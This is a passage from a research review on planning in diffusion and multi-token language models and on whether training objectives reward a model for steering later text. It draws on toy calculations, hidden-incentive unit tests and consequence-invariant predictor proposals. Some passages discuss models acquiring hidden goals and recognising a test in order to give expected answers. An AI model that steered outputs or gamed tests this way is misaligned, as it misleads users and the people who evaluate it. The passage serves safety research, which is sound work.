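| Model | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 9.73 | not given | 80.31 |
| Next-token, taught a solving order | 87.18 | 32.57 | 91.17 |
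| Masked, random order | 6.88 | 3.62 | 76.9 |
| Masked, highest probability first | 18.51 | 9.44 | 98.5 |
| Masked, largest margin first | 89.49 | 49.88 | 98.3 |

The masked model solved 13 times as many ordinary Sudokus with the best ordering rule as in random order, using the same weights. In random order it did slightly worse than the plain next-token model, so the training objective alone gave it no advantage. The next-token model also did much better once its training data included a good solving order. The masked model's lead on the harder puzzles is more impressive because the next-token model had 42 million parameters, seven times as many.

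A good order helps largely by making foresight unnecessary. A solver who always fills in a cell that is already certain never has to work out how a guess would affect the rest of the grid. Writing a path-star answer backwards has the same advantage. The masked model must recognise which cells are certain without having been taught to explicitly, but this depends on the current state of the grid and doesn't require predicting distant moves.

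Sudoku results also vary a lot between studies. Ye and colleagues' model solved every puzzle using the highest-probability rule, while Kim and colleagues' model, which was the same size, solved only 18.51 per cent with that rule. Kim and colleagues conclude that their puzzles were significantly harder.

### What more passes add

A diffusion model that fills in one token per pass processes the entire text in every pass. A next-token model also needs one pass per token, but each pass processes only the newest token and reads stored states for the rest. In tests by Bertolani and colleagues, the diffusion model Dream used about 1,200 times as much computation to answer a set of school mathematics questions as Qwen3-8B, a next-token model of similar size. Fast-dLLM, a block diffusion model, used less than twice as much as Qwen3-8B.

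The additional passes improve the results. When Bertolani and colleagues fixed the answer length at 1,024 tokens and increased the number of passes, Dream and LLaDA both became steadily more accurate on mathematics and programming, and their accuracy was still rising at one token per pass. In block diffusion, programming scores also improved almost in proportion to the number of passes per block, while mathematics scores suffered less when the model filled in several tokens at once.

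Extra passes can improve accuracy without the model planning further ahead. When it fills in fewer tokens per pass, fewer of them conflict, and each new token can take account of more finished text. If the benefit came from refining a plan, extra passes should help most on problems that need one. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) raised the number of passes for LLaDA from 128 to 256 on answers of 256 tokens. Accuracy rose from 75.6 to 79.3 per cent on GSM8K but fell from 35.8 to 34.4 per cent on the harder MATH-500.

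### Planning in general-purpose diffusion models

LLaDA and Dream are the two models that researchers have tested most. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, and its developers trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Dream has 7 billion parameters and started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a next-token model, before a further 580 billion tokens of diffusion training. LLaDA 1.5 adds reinforcement learning to LLaDA, and Bertolani and colleagues ran it in blocks. Their comparison gives each model's best accuracy, in per cent, over the settings they tried:

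| Model | Way of writing | Sudoku | GSM8K | HumanEval (code) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Left to right | 8.0 | 87.4 | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| Dream | Whole text | 75.0 | 77.8 | 57.9 | 71.7 |
| LLaDA | Whole text | 46.0 | 65.4 | 33.5 | 65.8 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | Blocks | 28.0 | 82.4 | 50.0 | 64.1 |
| Fast-dLLM | Blocks | 1.0 | 83.4 | 69.5 | 68.0 |

Dream and Fast-dLLM both have 7 billion parameters and started from next-token models, but only Dream can place a digit anywhere in a Sudoku grid at any time. Dream solved 75 per cent of the Sudokus, while Fast-dLLM solved 1 per cent. Fast-dLLM did better on school mathematics and programming, where each step builds on the one before. These results fit those of Kim and colleagues, who found that freedom of order was decisive for Sudoku. However, the two models also differ in their training data, and Dream used about 700 times as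 much computation per answer on GSM8K, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order.

The advantage is also fragile. St Sauver tested LLaDA on Sudokus that were only 4×4, and it solved at most 11.6 per cent without help. The prompt and the sampler's settings apparently matter as much as the kind of model.

Tool planning is closer to what people use AI agents for. *DiG-Plan* (Li and Zhang, 2026) gave models an instruction and a library of 23 tools. For example, if the instruction is to summarise an article, generate an image and check whether the image includes a playground, the right tools are summarisation, text-to-image and visual question answering. One model proposed a set of tools, and a next-token model then worked out which tools depended on which. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of chosen tools that are right with the share of right tools that the model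 chose.

The score was 0.729 with Dream as the proposer, 0.734 with LLaDA, and 0.661 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a next-token model. Dream started from Qwen2.5, so those two models are fairly closely matched. Li and Zhang attribute the difference to early commitment, in which a left-to-right model that picks one unsuitable tool chooses the rest to go with it. Searching more widely among the next-token model's outputs did not raise its score to the level of the diffusion models.

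Several details weaken the case for better planning. Dream scored 0.128 when it had to produce the whole plan alone, because it struggled to name the tools exactly. LLaDA2.0-mini, a later model from the LLaDA family, scored 0.535 at proposing tools for requests that needed several, compared with 0.603 for the next-token model. A simple search for the 15 tools whose descriptions best matched the instruction did as well as the next-token proposer, which suggests the task depends more on matching words to tools than on thinking ahead. Li and Zhang also credit diffusion with the ability to revise early decisions, but Dream is a masked model, and the standard sampler for such models never revises earlier choices.

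Their most striking figure comes from an artificial version of the task, in which ten proposals from a small masked model together included 94.3 per cent of the right tools, compared with 32.0 per cent for a next-token model of the same size. Judged on a single proposal, the two models were equally good. The next-token model's ten proposals were probably identical, because the results table labels it "greedy", which normally means that it always picks the likeliest token, and its best proposal out of ten was no better than its first. The measure also doesn't penalise wrong tools, so ten random selections, each containing half of the tools, would include over 99 per cent of the right ones.

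### Giving a diffusion model someone else's plan

If writing a whole answer at once gave diffusion models a good overall plan, a plan from another model should add little. St Sauver had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem, without seeing the correct answer, and put it in the prompts of LLaDA and of LLaMA 3.1 8B, a next-token model of the same size. These are the percentages of problems solved:

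| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA with plan | LLaMA | LLaMA with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 | 87.7 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 | 35.8 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 49.6 |
| Countdown | 19.1 | 31.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |

On GSM8K, the plans helped LLaDA about twice as much as LLaMA. St Sauver explains this as a coordination problem. A next-token model has already written the 50th word when it generates the 51st, whereas a diffusion model in its first passes has to make the 50th and 500th words fit together while both are still masked. A plan in the prompt gives the model fixed text to match at every position. LLaDA's attention is consistent with this explanation. In the first pass, the answer positions attended to the plan 1.8 times as much as its length would predict, and this excess disappeared as the answer was filled in.

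A weaker model also has more room to improve, which could account for some of the difference. To test this, St Sauver compressed LLaMA until it solved 73.2 per cent of the GSM8K problems unaided. Plans then raised its score by 7.1 points, still less than LLaDA's 11.6, although the compression also caused repetition in about 5 per cent of the answers it gave with a plan. On MATH-500, the two models gained about equally. On Countdown, their scores were equal both without and with plans. Ye and colleagues' specialised diffusion model solved twice as many puzzles of this kind as its rival, but LLaDA showed no such advantage over LLaMA.

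The content of the plan mattered more than its presence. Plans with a wrong strategy lowered LLaDA's score on GSM8K by 16.3 points, while plans with the right strategy and wrong numbers lowered it by only 1.1. When LLaDA wrote its own plan first, its score stayed about the same, at 74.9 per cent. Plans written by LLaMA 3.1 8B, an autoregressive model, were no better, leaving LLaDA's score at 74.0 per cent. No model of this size wrote plans that helped, so this failure of planning isn't specific to diffusion models.

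*Latent-DARM* (Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reversed the roles and had LLaDA plan for Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller next-token model. On DART, a set of maths problems with five difficulty levels, LLaDA's written plans raised the smaller model's accuracy on the three easiest levels but lowered it on the two hardest, including a drop from 36.5 to 27.0 per cent on the hardest. Giving the smaller model LLaDA's internal states instead of its written plans raised accuracy on the hardest level to as much as 54.0 per cent. But this required a connecting network trained on 35,000 problems, most of them from DART, so the gain may reflect what that network learned about the problems rather than the quality of LLaDA's plans.

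Fine-tuning on puzzles doesn't seem to restore a large advantage either. *LaDiR* (2025) compares a third method with fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and LLaDA on Countdown. The third method beat LLaMA by more than 25 per cent and LLaDA by more than 20, which suggests that LLaDA was only slightly ahead of LLaMA.

### The strongest diffusion models of 2026

The leading diffusion models now compete mainly on speed. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced Google's open model in *DiffusionGemma* in June, emphasising that it writes up to four times faster. It has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them for each token. Google DeepMind compares it with Mercury 2, which is available only as a paid service, the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA 2.1 Flash, and a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA. None of them was both faster than DiffusionGemma and more accurate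 on difficult science questions and programming problems.

Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by fine-tuning Gemma 4, a next-token model, on less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4 was trained on. The conversion made it less accurate than Gemma 4, and Google DeepMind recommends it when speed is critical. DiffusionGemma writes blocks of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, or roughly 20 tokens per pass, compared with three to six for a next-token model using the best speculative decoding. It can still write from left to right, with only a small further loss of quality.

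A newer type of model adds noise to token embeddings rather than to the tokens themselves. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, describes a revival of this approach but notes that most language models still write one token at a time. The largest example is Sigma, which has versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Mardani (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, reports that Sigma is competitive with masked diffusion and next-token models on standard math and programming tests. Like DiffusionGemma, Sigma started from the weights of a next-token model and writes in blocks.

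These design choices remove much of what helped smaller diffusion models with puzzles. Dream did best on Sudoku when it could fill in any cell of the grid, and accuracy in mathematics and programming was highest with one token per pass. A model that finalizes 20 tokens at a time within one block has less freedom to choose their order and is more likely to pick tokens that conflict. It can still choose the beginning of a block to fit its end, which a next-token model can't do, but published tests don't yet show whether it uses this ability to plan.

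Some developers now use left-to-right generation for planning. In Planned Diffusion, which Jin (2026) presents in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, the model first writes an outline from left to right, marking which parts of the answer don't depend on one another, then fills in those parts in parallel by diffusion. Li and Zhang did the reverse, using diffusion to choose the tools and a next-token model to put them in order.

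## Which objectives give a model a reason to influence later text?

A model that looks further ahead could do so to predict later text or to choose words that steer it in a particular direction. Pretraining rewards the first, but whether it also rewards the second depends on where the training targets come from, not on how many tokens the model predicts at once.

### Targets that no output can change

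Suppose a training text contains "She moved to San Francisco in June", and the model gives "Los" the highest probability after "to". The next target is still "Francisco", and its context still ends in "San", because both come from a fixed text. Each prediction affects only the loss for its own token. That loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so favouring words that would be easier to continue from doesn't reduce the total loss.

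Adding more targets doesn't give a model a reason to influence later text. Parallel heads predict "San", "Francisco", "in" and "June" from the state at "to", but all four words are already in the text. DeepSeek's module receives "San" from the text even when the main model expected "Los", so the main model cannot use its output to help the module. In teacherless training, dummy tokens replace the answer in the input, so the model never receives its own answer. The Belief State Transformer predicts from the beginning and end of a finished text. A masked diffusion model fills randomly chosen gaps, and the words around them come from the original text.

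Soft-MTP, next-latent prediction and LightMTP are newer objectives that train the model to match its own later predictions or states. All three hold these targets fixed. Even if they didn't, the model could change only its internal states, not the text, because it computes the later states from the true tokens.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a safety argument on a stricter version of this condition, called consequence-invariance. It requires that the loss, the update rule and the choice between saved versions of a model not reward a predictor for what happens after its answers are released. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own forecasts, but training gives it no reason to prefer some effects over others. The proposed predictor, which is still a design, would estimate whether statements are true rather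 than continue text.

### What a shared trunk can sacrifice

In Oesterheld's toy model, a shared component f feeds two predictors, g₁ and g₂, and a small f trades some accuracy on the first target for accuracy on the second. The same trade-off applies to the trunk of a language model. Wu and colleagues split the training gradient of Pythia-410M into a part from the immediate prediction and a part from later ones, and the immediate part was larger throughout training. Extra prediction heads shift this balance towards later tokens, which may be one reason standard multi-token training made next-token prediction worse in Teoh's experiments.

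The trunk can also compute information for later predictions at positions where there is little to predict. When Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to multiply, padding the numbers with zeros made the ordinary model more accurate but made the myopic model, which had no gradient from later losses, less accurate.

A network can trade accuracy now for accuracy later without having distant goals, because the trade concerns only how it divides its limited capacity. A trunk that uses some of that capacity to prepare for "June" may predict "San" less well, but training gives it no incentive to favour "Los" for the sake of the text that would follow.

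Oesterheld also considered what would happen if g₂ received g₁'s own prediction in training instead of the true first target. If g₁ were still trained only on the first loss, training would not push it to help g₂. But f is trained on both losses, so it could learn to make g₁ produce an output useful to g₂, such as the number with another Fibonacci number hidden in its decimals. Stopping the gradient at g₁'s prediction would prevent this. So a model trained with neither teacher forcing nor a blocked gradient could learn this kind of steering.

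### An easy branch and a hard one

A language whose sequences are two tokens long shows how much the source of the targets matters. The first token is A or B with equal probability. After A, the second token is always the same. After B, it is one of four equally likely tokens. Let p be the probability the model gives A, and assume it predicts the second token as well as possible, so that its loss on that token is 0 after A and log 4 (about 1.39) after B.

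On fixed text, half of the examples begin with B whatever the model does, so the expected loss is

L_fixed = −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p) + ½ log 4.

The last term does not contain p. The other two are lowest at p = 0.5, the true frequency.

Now suppose that the first loss stays the same, but the model samples its own first token and the second loss applies to whatever follows that token. The hard branch then comes up with probability 1 − p instead of one half:

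L_sampled = −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log 4.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

−1/(2p) + 1/(2(1 − p)) − log 4 = 0,

which rearranges to 2 log 4 · p² + (2 − 2 log 4) p − 1 = 0. The positive solution is p ≈ 0.76.

| Probability of A | First loss | Second loss, fixed text | Total, fixed text | Second loss, own sample | Total, own sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
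| 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 1.54 | 0.33 | 1.18 |
| 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 1.90 | 0.14 | 1.34 |

When the model trains on its own samples, shifting toward A raises the loss on the first token by 0.16 but lowers the loss on the second by 0.36. This rewards the model for writing A more often than A occurs in the data, because A makes the later text easy to predict. On fixed text, the same shift would only raise the total loss.

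The second calculation needs two things that ordinary pretraining lacks. One is a source for the second token. A corpus text that begins with B does not show what would have followed A, so a person, a simulator or another model has to supply that continuation.

The other is a training method that gives the first token credit for the second loss. Write ℓ(y) for the second loss after a sampled token y. The gradient of its expected value has two parts:

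∇ Σ p(y) ℓ(y) = Σ p(y) ∇ℓ(y) + Σ ℓ(y) ∇p(y).

The first part improves the second prediction, taking the sampled token as given. Only the second part changes how often the model samples each token. Ordinary backpropagation does not pass through the random draw, so it omits the second part and p would stay at 0.5. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, estimates the second part by making sampled tokens more likely when a good score follows them.

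*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for this difference. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training. On fixed text, the incentive to favour A is absent. On sampled text, it is hidden (present but not revealed) under ordinary backpropagation and revealed under REINFORCE.

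### Two meanings of "sequence-level"

People use "sequence-level" for two kinds of objective. One scores the model's own rollouts, which gives the model a reason to influence later text. The other maximises the likelihood of whole texts from the corpus. By the chain rule, this is the same as next-token training, so it adds no such reason.

Energy-based fine-tuning belongs to the second group, though its goal is still to match real text. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, give the example of a text that begins "The kids were excited because" and continues "it was the last day". The model writes several continuations of its own, such as one about the start of the summer break and one about the circus. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the true continuation and the sampled ones, and its internal states at three depths serve as a long list of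 features, φ. The loss is the squared distance between the average features of the model's continuations and those of real ones:

L = E ‖ E[φ(ŷ)] − E[φ(y)] ‖²,

where ŷ is a continuation from the model, y a real one, and the outer average runs over contexts. Training uses REINFORCE, and the reward for the j-th of n samples is

rⱼ = 2 φ(ŷⱼ)·φ(y) − (2/(n − 1)) Σ φ(ŷⱼ)·φ(ŷₖ),

with the sum over the other samples k. The first term rewards similarity to the true continuation, and the second penalises similarity to the model's other attempts.

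Each rollout is eight tokens long, and the first token gets credit for the other seven. The model therefore has a reason to influence later text, but only up to the eighth token, because the next context comes from the corpus. It also has no reason to prefer predictable text. If the features are detailed enough, only the true distribution minimises the loss, as with next-token training. In the two-token language, with a separate feature for each possible text, the loss is 1.25(p − 0.5)², which is lowest at 0.5. Producing the 0.76 requires a score that favours predictable text, as well as rollouts and credit.

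A small change to the reward can introduce such a preference. Jelassi and colleagues describe an optional version that multiplies the penalty for similar samples by a factor below 1, which makes samples less diverse but closer to the reference. With a factor of 0.5 and the same features, the best probability of A rises to 0.8, because the repeated continuation after A scores well while the reward after B is split among four continuations.

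In programming tests, the standard method did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both accuracy and next-token loss. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only code that passed its tests reached similar accuracy, but left next-token loss much worse than it was before that training. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports consistent gains for models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all of which had already finished pretraining.

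### Rollouts during pretraining

Other groups have moved rollouts closer to pretraining or made them part of it. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a model reads part of a text, writes out its reasoning, and then guesses what comes next. It earns 1 point if the guess exactly matches the beginning of the true continuation and 0 otherwise. Each word it samples while reasoning can affect the rest of the reasoning and the guess, so the model has a reason to choose those words for their effects. But the guess does not change the text, and the next problem starts from the true text again.

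Although the method is named for pretraining, Dong and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason. They trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems, which raised accuracy on the hardest tokens from 20.4 to 23.8 per cent.

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) rewards a thought for how much it helps predict a single token of the corpus. If the model gives the true token a probability of 0.5 after thinking, and a slowly updated copy gives it 0.2 without thinking, the reward is log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. The method computes the reward separately at each position and credits only the thought's tokens, so a thought's effects on later positions don't change its reward. On a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, it raised the average benchmark score from 30.3 to 36.0 per cent, compared with 30.9 for further next-token training on the same tokens.

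The moving comparison creates a less obvious incentive. Because the copy follows the model, if the model got worse at predicting without a thought, the copy would eventually get worse too, and the model would earn larger rewards. Training doesn't credit any thought for this delayed effect, so in Krueger and colleagues' terms the incentive is present but hidden.

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li et al., 2025) trains a model to predict a whole sentence, and a second model judges whether that sentence means the same as the beginning of the real continuation. The target is fixed here too, but scoring several sampled tokens together can still favour predictable text. If a model of the two-token language had to guess both tokens, A and its only successor would be right half the time, while B and any one of its successors would be right one time in eight, so the best strategy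 would be to write A every time. Li and colleagues accept a correct prefix, which weakens this effect because the model can stop before the hard part.

These methods leave the corpus unchanged. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) says the same of reinforcement pretraining in general, and calls its reliance on next-token rewards a limitation. For safety, that reliance is an advantage, because the model can't influence any text after its own guess.

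In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) split each document into chunks of 128 tokens, and the model being trained writes its own version of the next chunk. A fully trained model then compares this version with the original chunk, and sometimes a rewritten one, for quality, safety or factual accuracy. Training favours the best candidate, which need not resemble the original. Early on, the original or rewritten text is usually judged best, but the model's own versions matter more as they improve.

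Here an early token can earn credit for leading to a continuation that the judge rates higher. The researchers partly intend this, because they want the model to turn away from an unsafe passage instead of continuing it. But a judge that checks for factual errors could also reward a model for staying vague or avoiding subjects it knows little about. The influence ends after 128 tokens, when the next chunk begins from the original document. The judged quality of the writing improved both when Tan and colleagues used the method to continue pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter model and when they used it to train one from scratch.

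In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early a model can learn from the results of its own text. They rewarded checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model for reaching the right answer to mathematics problems. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, this raised the score on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 per cent, although some runs from early checkpoints failed to improve. Every step of a solution gets credit for the final answer, so the model has a clear reason to write steps that lead to the right one. Developers could evidently add this kind of reward long before pretraining ends.

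Multi-token prediction can give a model a reason to influence later text, depending on how developers use it after pretraining. *Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration* (2026) describes the role of the extra modules during later reinforcement learning as largely unresolved. If developers keep training the modules with log loss on the model's rollouts, the targets depend on the model, and more predictable rollouts would lower the loss. But the log loss treats the rollouts as fixed, so training does not favor predictable rollouts for this reason unless the developers also include the modules' loss in the reward.

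### When earlier models wrote the text

The fixed-target argument applies to a single training run. Much new text on the internet comes from language models, and developers also use models to generate training text, so the output of one model can become a target for the next.

Even then, the model's outputs don't change its targets during a training run, and a perfect predictor would only copy the frequencies in its data. The pressure can come from how texts are selected for training. Suppose a filter keeps every text in the two-token language that begins with A but discards half of those that begin with B, perhaps because they look noisy. The share of A rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If the next model learns that frequency exactly, and its output goes through the same filter, the share rises to 80 per cent. Successive models move steadily towards A, the easy branch, even though each one trains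 on fixed text with an ordinary loss.

A model trained with a log loss on fixed text can also acquire behaviour that another model learned from the consequences of its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) saved the texts a model wrote during reinforcement learning, then trained a fresh copy of the base model to predict them in their original order, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The copy matched the original's performance, and training on only the texts from the last few steps was often enough. The effect would be weaker in pretraining, where such texts would be mixed with many others.

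Bengio and colleagues would let the data for a later run include the observed effects of a predictor's answers, but only as ordinary observations, never as a reason to prefer one version of the predictor. This rules out selection within a run. Their guarantee also assumes that nobody has biased the dataset, and the filter in the example would bias it.

### Goals from authors and goals from training

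A second objection is that people write with goals in mind. A model that imitates a salesperson will write sentences meant to bring about a sale, even though no sale ever affected its loss. janus described these as the goals of the simulated character rather than of the predictor, but the effect on a customer would be much the same. Bengio and colleagues would address the problem by changing the data. Their system would record most text as a claim by a particular source, for example that a certain website said the Earth is flat, and treat the truth of the claim as a separate question. Users would then ask the system what is true instead of what someone would write next.

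The third objection is that a network might acquire a goal that its training never rewarded. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) describes one way this could happen, based on functional decision theory. An agent following this theory chooses as if it were deciding for every copy of itself. It might sacrifice accuracy on the present example to make future examples more predictable, in effect cooperating with its future copies. This achieves nothing when the text already exists, but a model might still do it if it believed that similar models had written the text.

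*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that consequence-blindness is hard even to define. A prediction can affect its own accuracy through the people who read it or other AI systems that anticipate it, and it can change which questions people ask next. According to the paper, it is unclear whether realistic training favours models that ignore all these effects.

A public forecast that a bank will fail, for instance, may cause the withdrawals that ruin it, while a reassuring forecast may save it. Either forecast would be accurate, and training on past text favors neither. Bengio and colleagues propose that the predictor estimate what happens if it announces a given probability, and that a separate program choose between self-consistent answers using explicit rules that people can inspect.

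For the danger of a hidden goal, they offer a bound:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among predictors with similar loss, and C measures how much training can increase that share by accident. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards such coordination. They prove the bound, but not that C and R are small in any real system. The predictor in their argument also does not start from a pretrained language model, so the bound does not directly apply to today's models.

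### Testing for steering

In 2022, Murphy and Megan Kinniment published the experiment described earlier, which used neutral labels for toxic and friendly statements. They expected fine-tuned models to steer because feedback on a whole answer gives early tokens credit for later ones. In control pairs, where both statements were toxic or both were harmless, the models divided their probability almost evenly. The prompts combined about 32 sets of statements with about 25 templates, so they were far from independent.

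The researchers realised that a model might avoid any label next to offensive words, so they designed a follow-up experiment. Some prompts would require only the label as an answer, while others would imply that the model had to repeat the whole statement. If a model avoided the toxic option more strongly with the second kind of prompt, the most likely explanation would be that it was looking ahead to the offensive words. The follow-up was still under way when they published the first experiment.

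Commenters questioned whether even this would separate the two explanations. One pointed out that a plain next-token model would also avoid the toxic label if the prompt described an assistant that never says anything offensive, because it would be predicting what such an assistant does. Murphy replied that the test is informative only without such a prompt and for models that have trained on whole answers. But fine-tuning may teach a model to behave as though the prompt were always there, which makes this defence hard to apply.

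Another commenter objected that for a loss such as log loss, the best prediction of the next token is the same whether or not later tokens are taken into account. That is correct for fixed text, where the best value of p is 0.5 either way, but not when the model's own samples determine the later losses, the case that interested Murphy and Kinniment. Most of the InstructGPT models they tested fell between these two cases. The fine-tuning loss did not reward consequences, but the human ratings used to select some of the training outputs could, like the filter in the two-token example.

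### A unit test for consequence-blindness

Krueger and colleagues took a different approach and tested learning methods in environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly find any incentive that its training revealed. In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it cannot see:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
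|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the reward on the next move by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its present reward, so it passes the test if it learns to defect. Cooperation would show that it had learned to give up present reward for future reward.

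The test also has a supervised learning version, in which a system predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best prediction for both is 0, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable on the next step. A system fails the test if it learns to make this error deliberately.

Plain gradient-based learners almost always passed both tests. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners whose earlier actions had improved their later situation scored better and so were copied, although no individual learner was trained to look ahead. Learners failed more often when the population was larger or copying was more frequent.

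Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed in three of five runs even without a population. In the failed runs, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. When an agent mostly repeats its favourite move, it has usually just cooperated when it cooperates, and gets a reward of 0, and has usually just defected when it defects, and gets −0.5. It can therefore credit the present move with the benefit of the previous one.

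To fix this, the researchers rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner cooperated, another received the benefit. In most settings, this reduced failures to nearly the level of plain training. It did not work in a simulated news service, where population-based training produced more accurate recommendations but also larger changes in readers' interests.

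Companies that train language models also choose between versions. Comparing versions by log loss on a fixed set of texts cannot reveal an incentive to steer, because no version can change those texts. But if companies compare versions by how users behave after release, their choice depends partly on the effects of what each version wrote.

One of the test's designers later proposed applying it to pretrained language models, to detect any that had acquired goals of their own. But the test evaluates learning methods, so a finished model would first have to learn what to maximise. Explaining the game in a prompt would make the result depend on the wording. Fine-tuning the model on the game, with rewards only for the present move, would be more direct, and the designer would treat a failure as fairly strong evidence of danger. However, the model might recognise the test from its training data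 and give the expected responses.

A commenter added that a model could cooperate because it was imitating a far-sighted player. The test's designer suggested making the test unlike anything in the training data, perhaps by using an invented language, so that imitation could not explain the result.

### Multi-token and diffusion models

Nobody appears to have published either test on a base model trained with multi-token prediction or masked diffusion. If the fixed-target argument is right, such models should steer no more than next-token models do. Researchers could check this on a small scale by training one model with each objective on the two-token language and measuring whether the probability of A stays near 0.5. For natural text, they could use Murphy and Kinniment's idea of a rare string followed by a long run of the letter "a".

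Researchers would have to separate the model from the sampler, the program that uses it to generate text. Suppose that 40 per cent of the training texts begin with A and 60 per cent with B. A diffusion model that has learned these frequencies perfectly gives B a probability of 0.6 at the first position and A a probability of 0.4, so the margin between the two most likely tokens is 0.2. At the second position, A's only successor has a probability of 0.4 and each of B's four successors has 0.15, so the margin is 0.25. A sampler that fills the position with the largest margin first, and always picks the most likely token, will write A's successor and then A. Every text it generates will therefore begin with A, although most of the training texts begin with B.

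The same problem arises when a next-token model generates text with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable one. The text that begins with A has a probability of 0.4, and no text that begins with B has more than 0.15, so beam search returns the one that begins with A. In both cases the output favours the easy branch, although training gave the model no reason to favour it. Researchers would therefore have to compare the network's probabilities with the frequencies in the training text, instead of counting how often the generated text begins with A.
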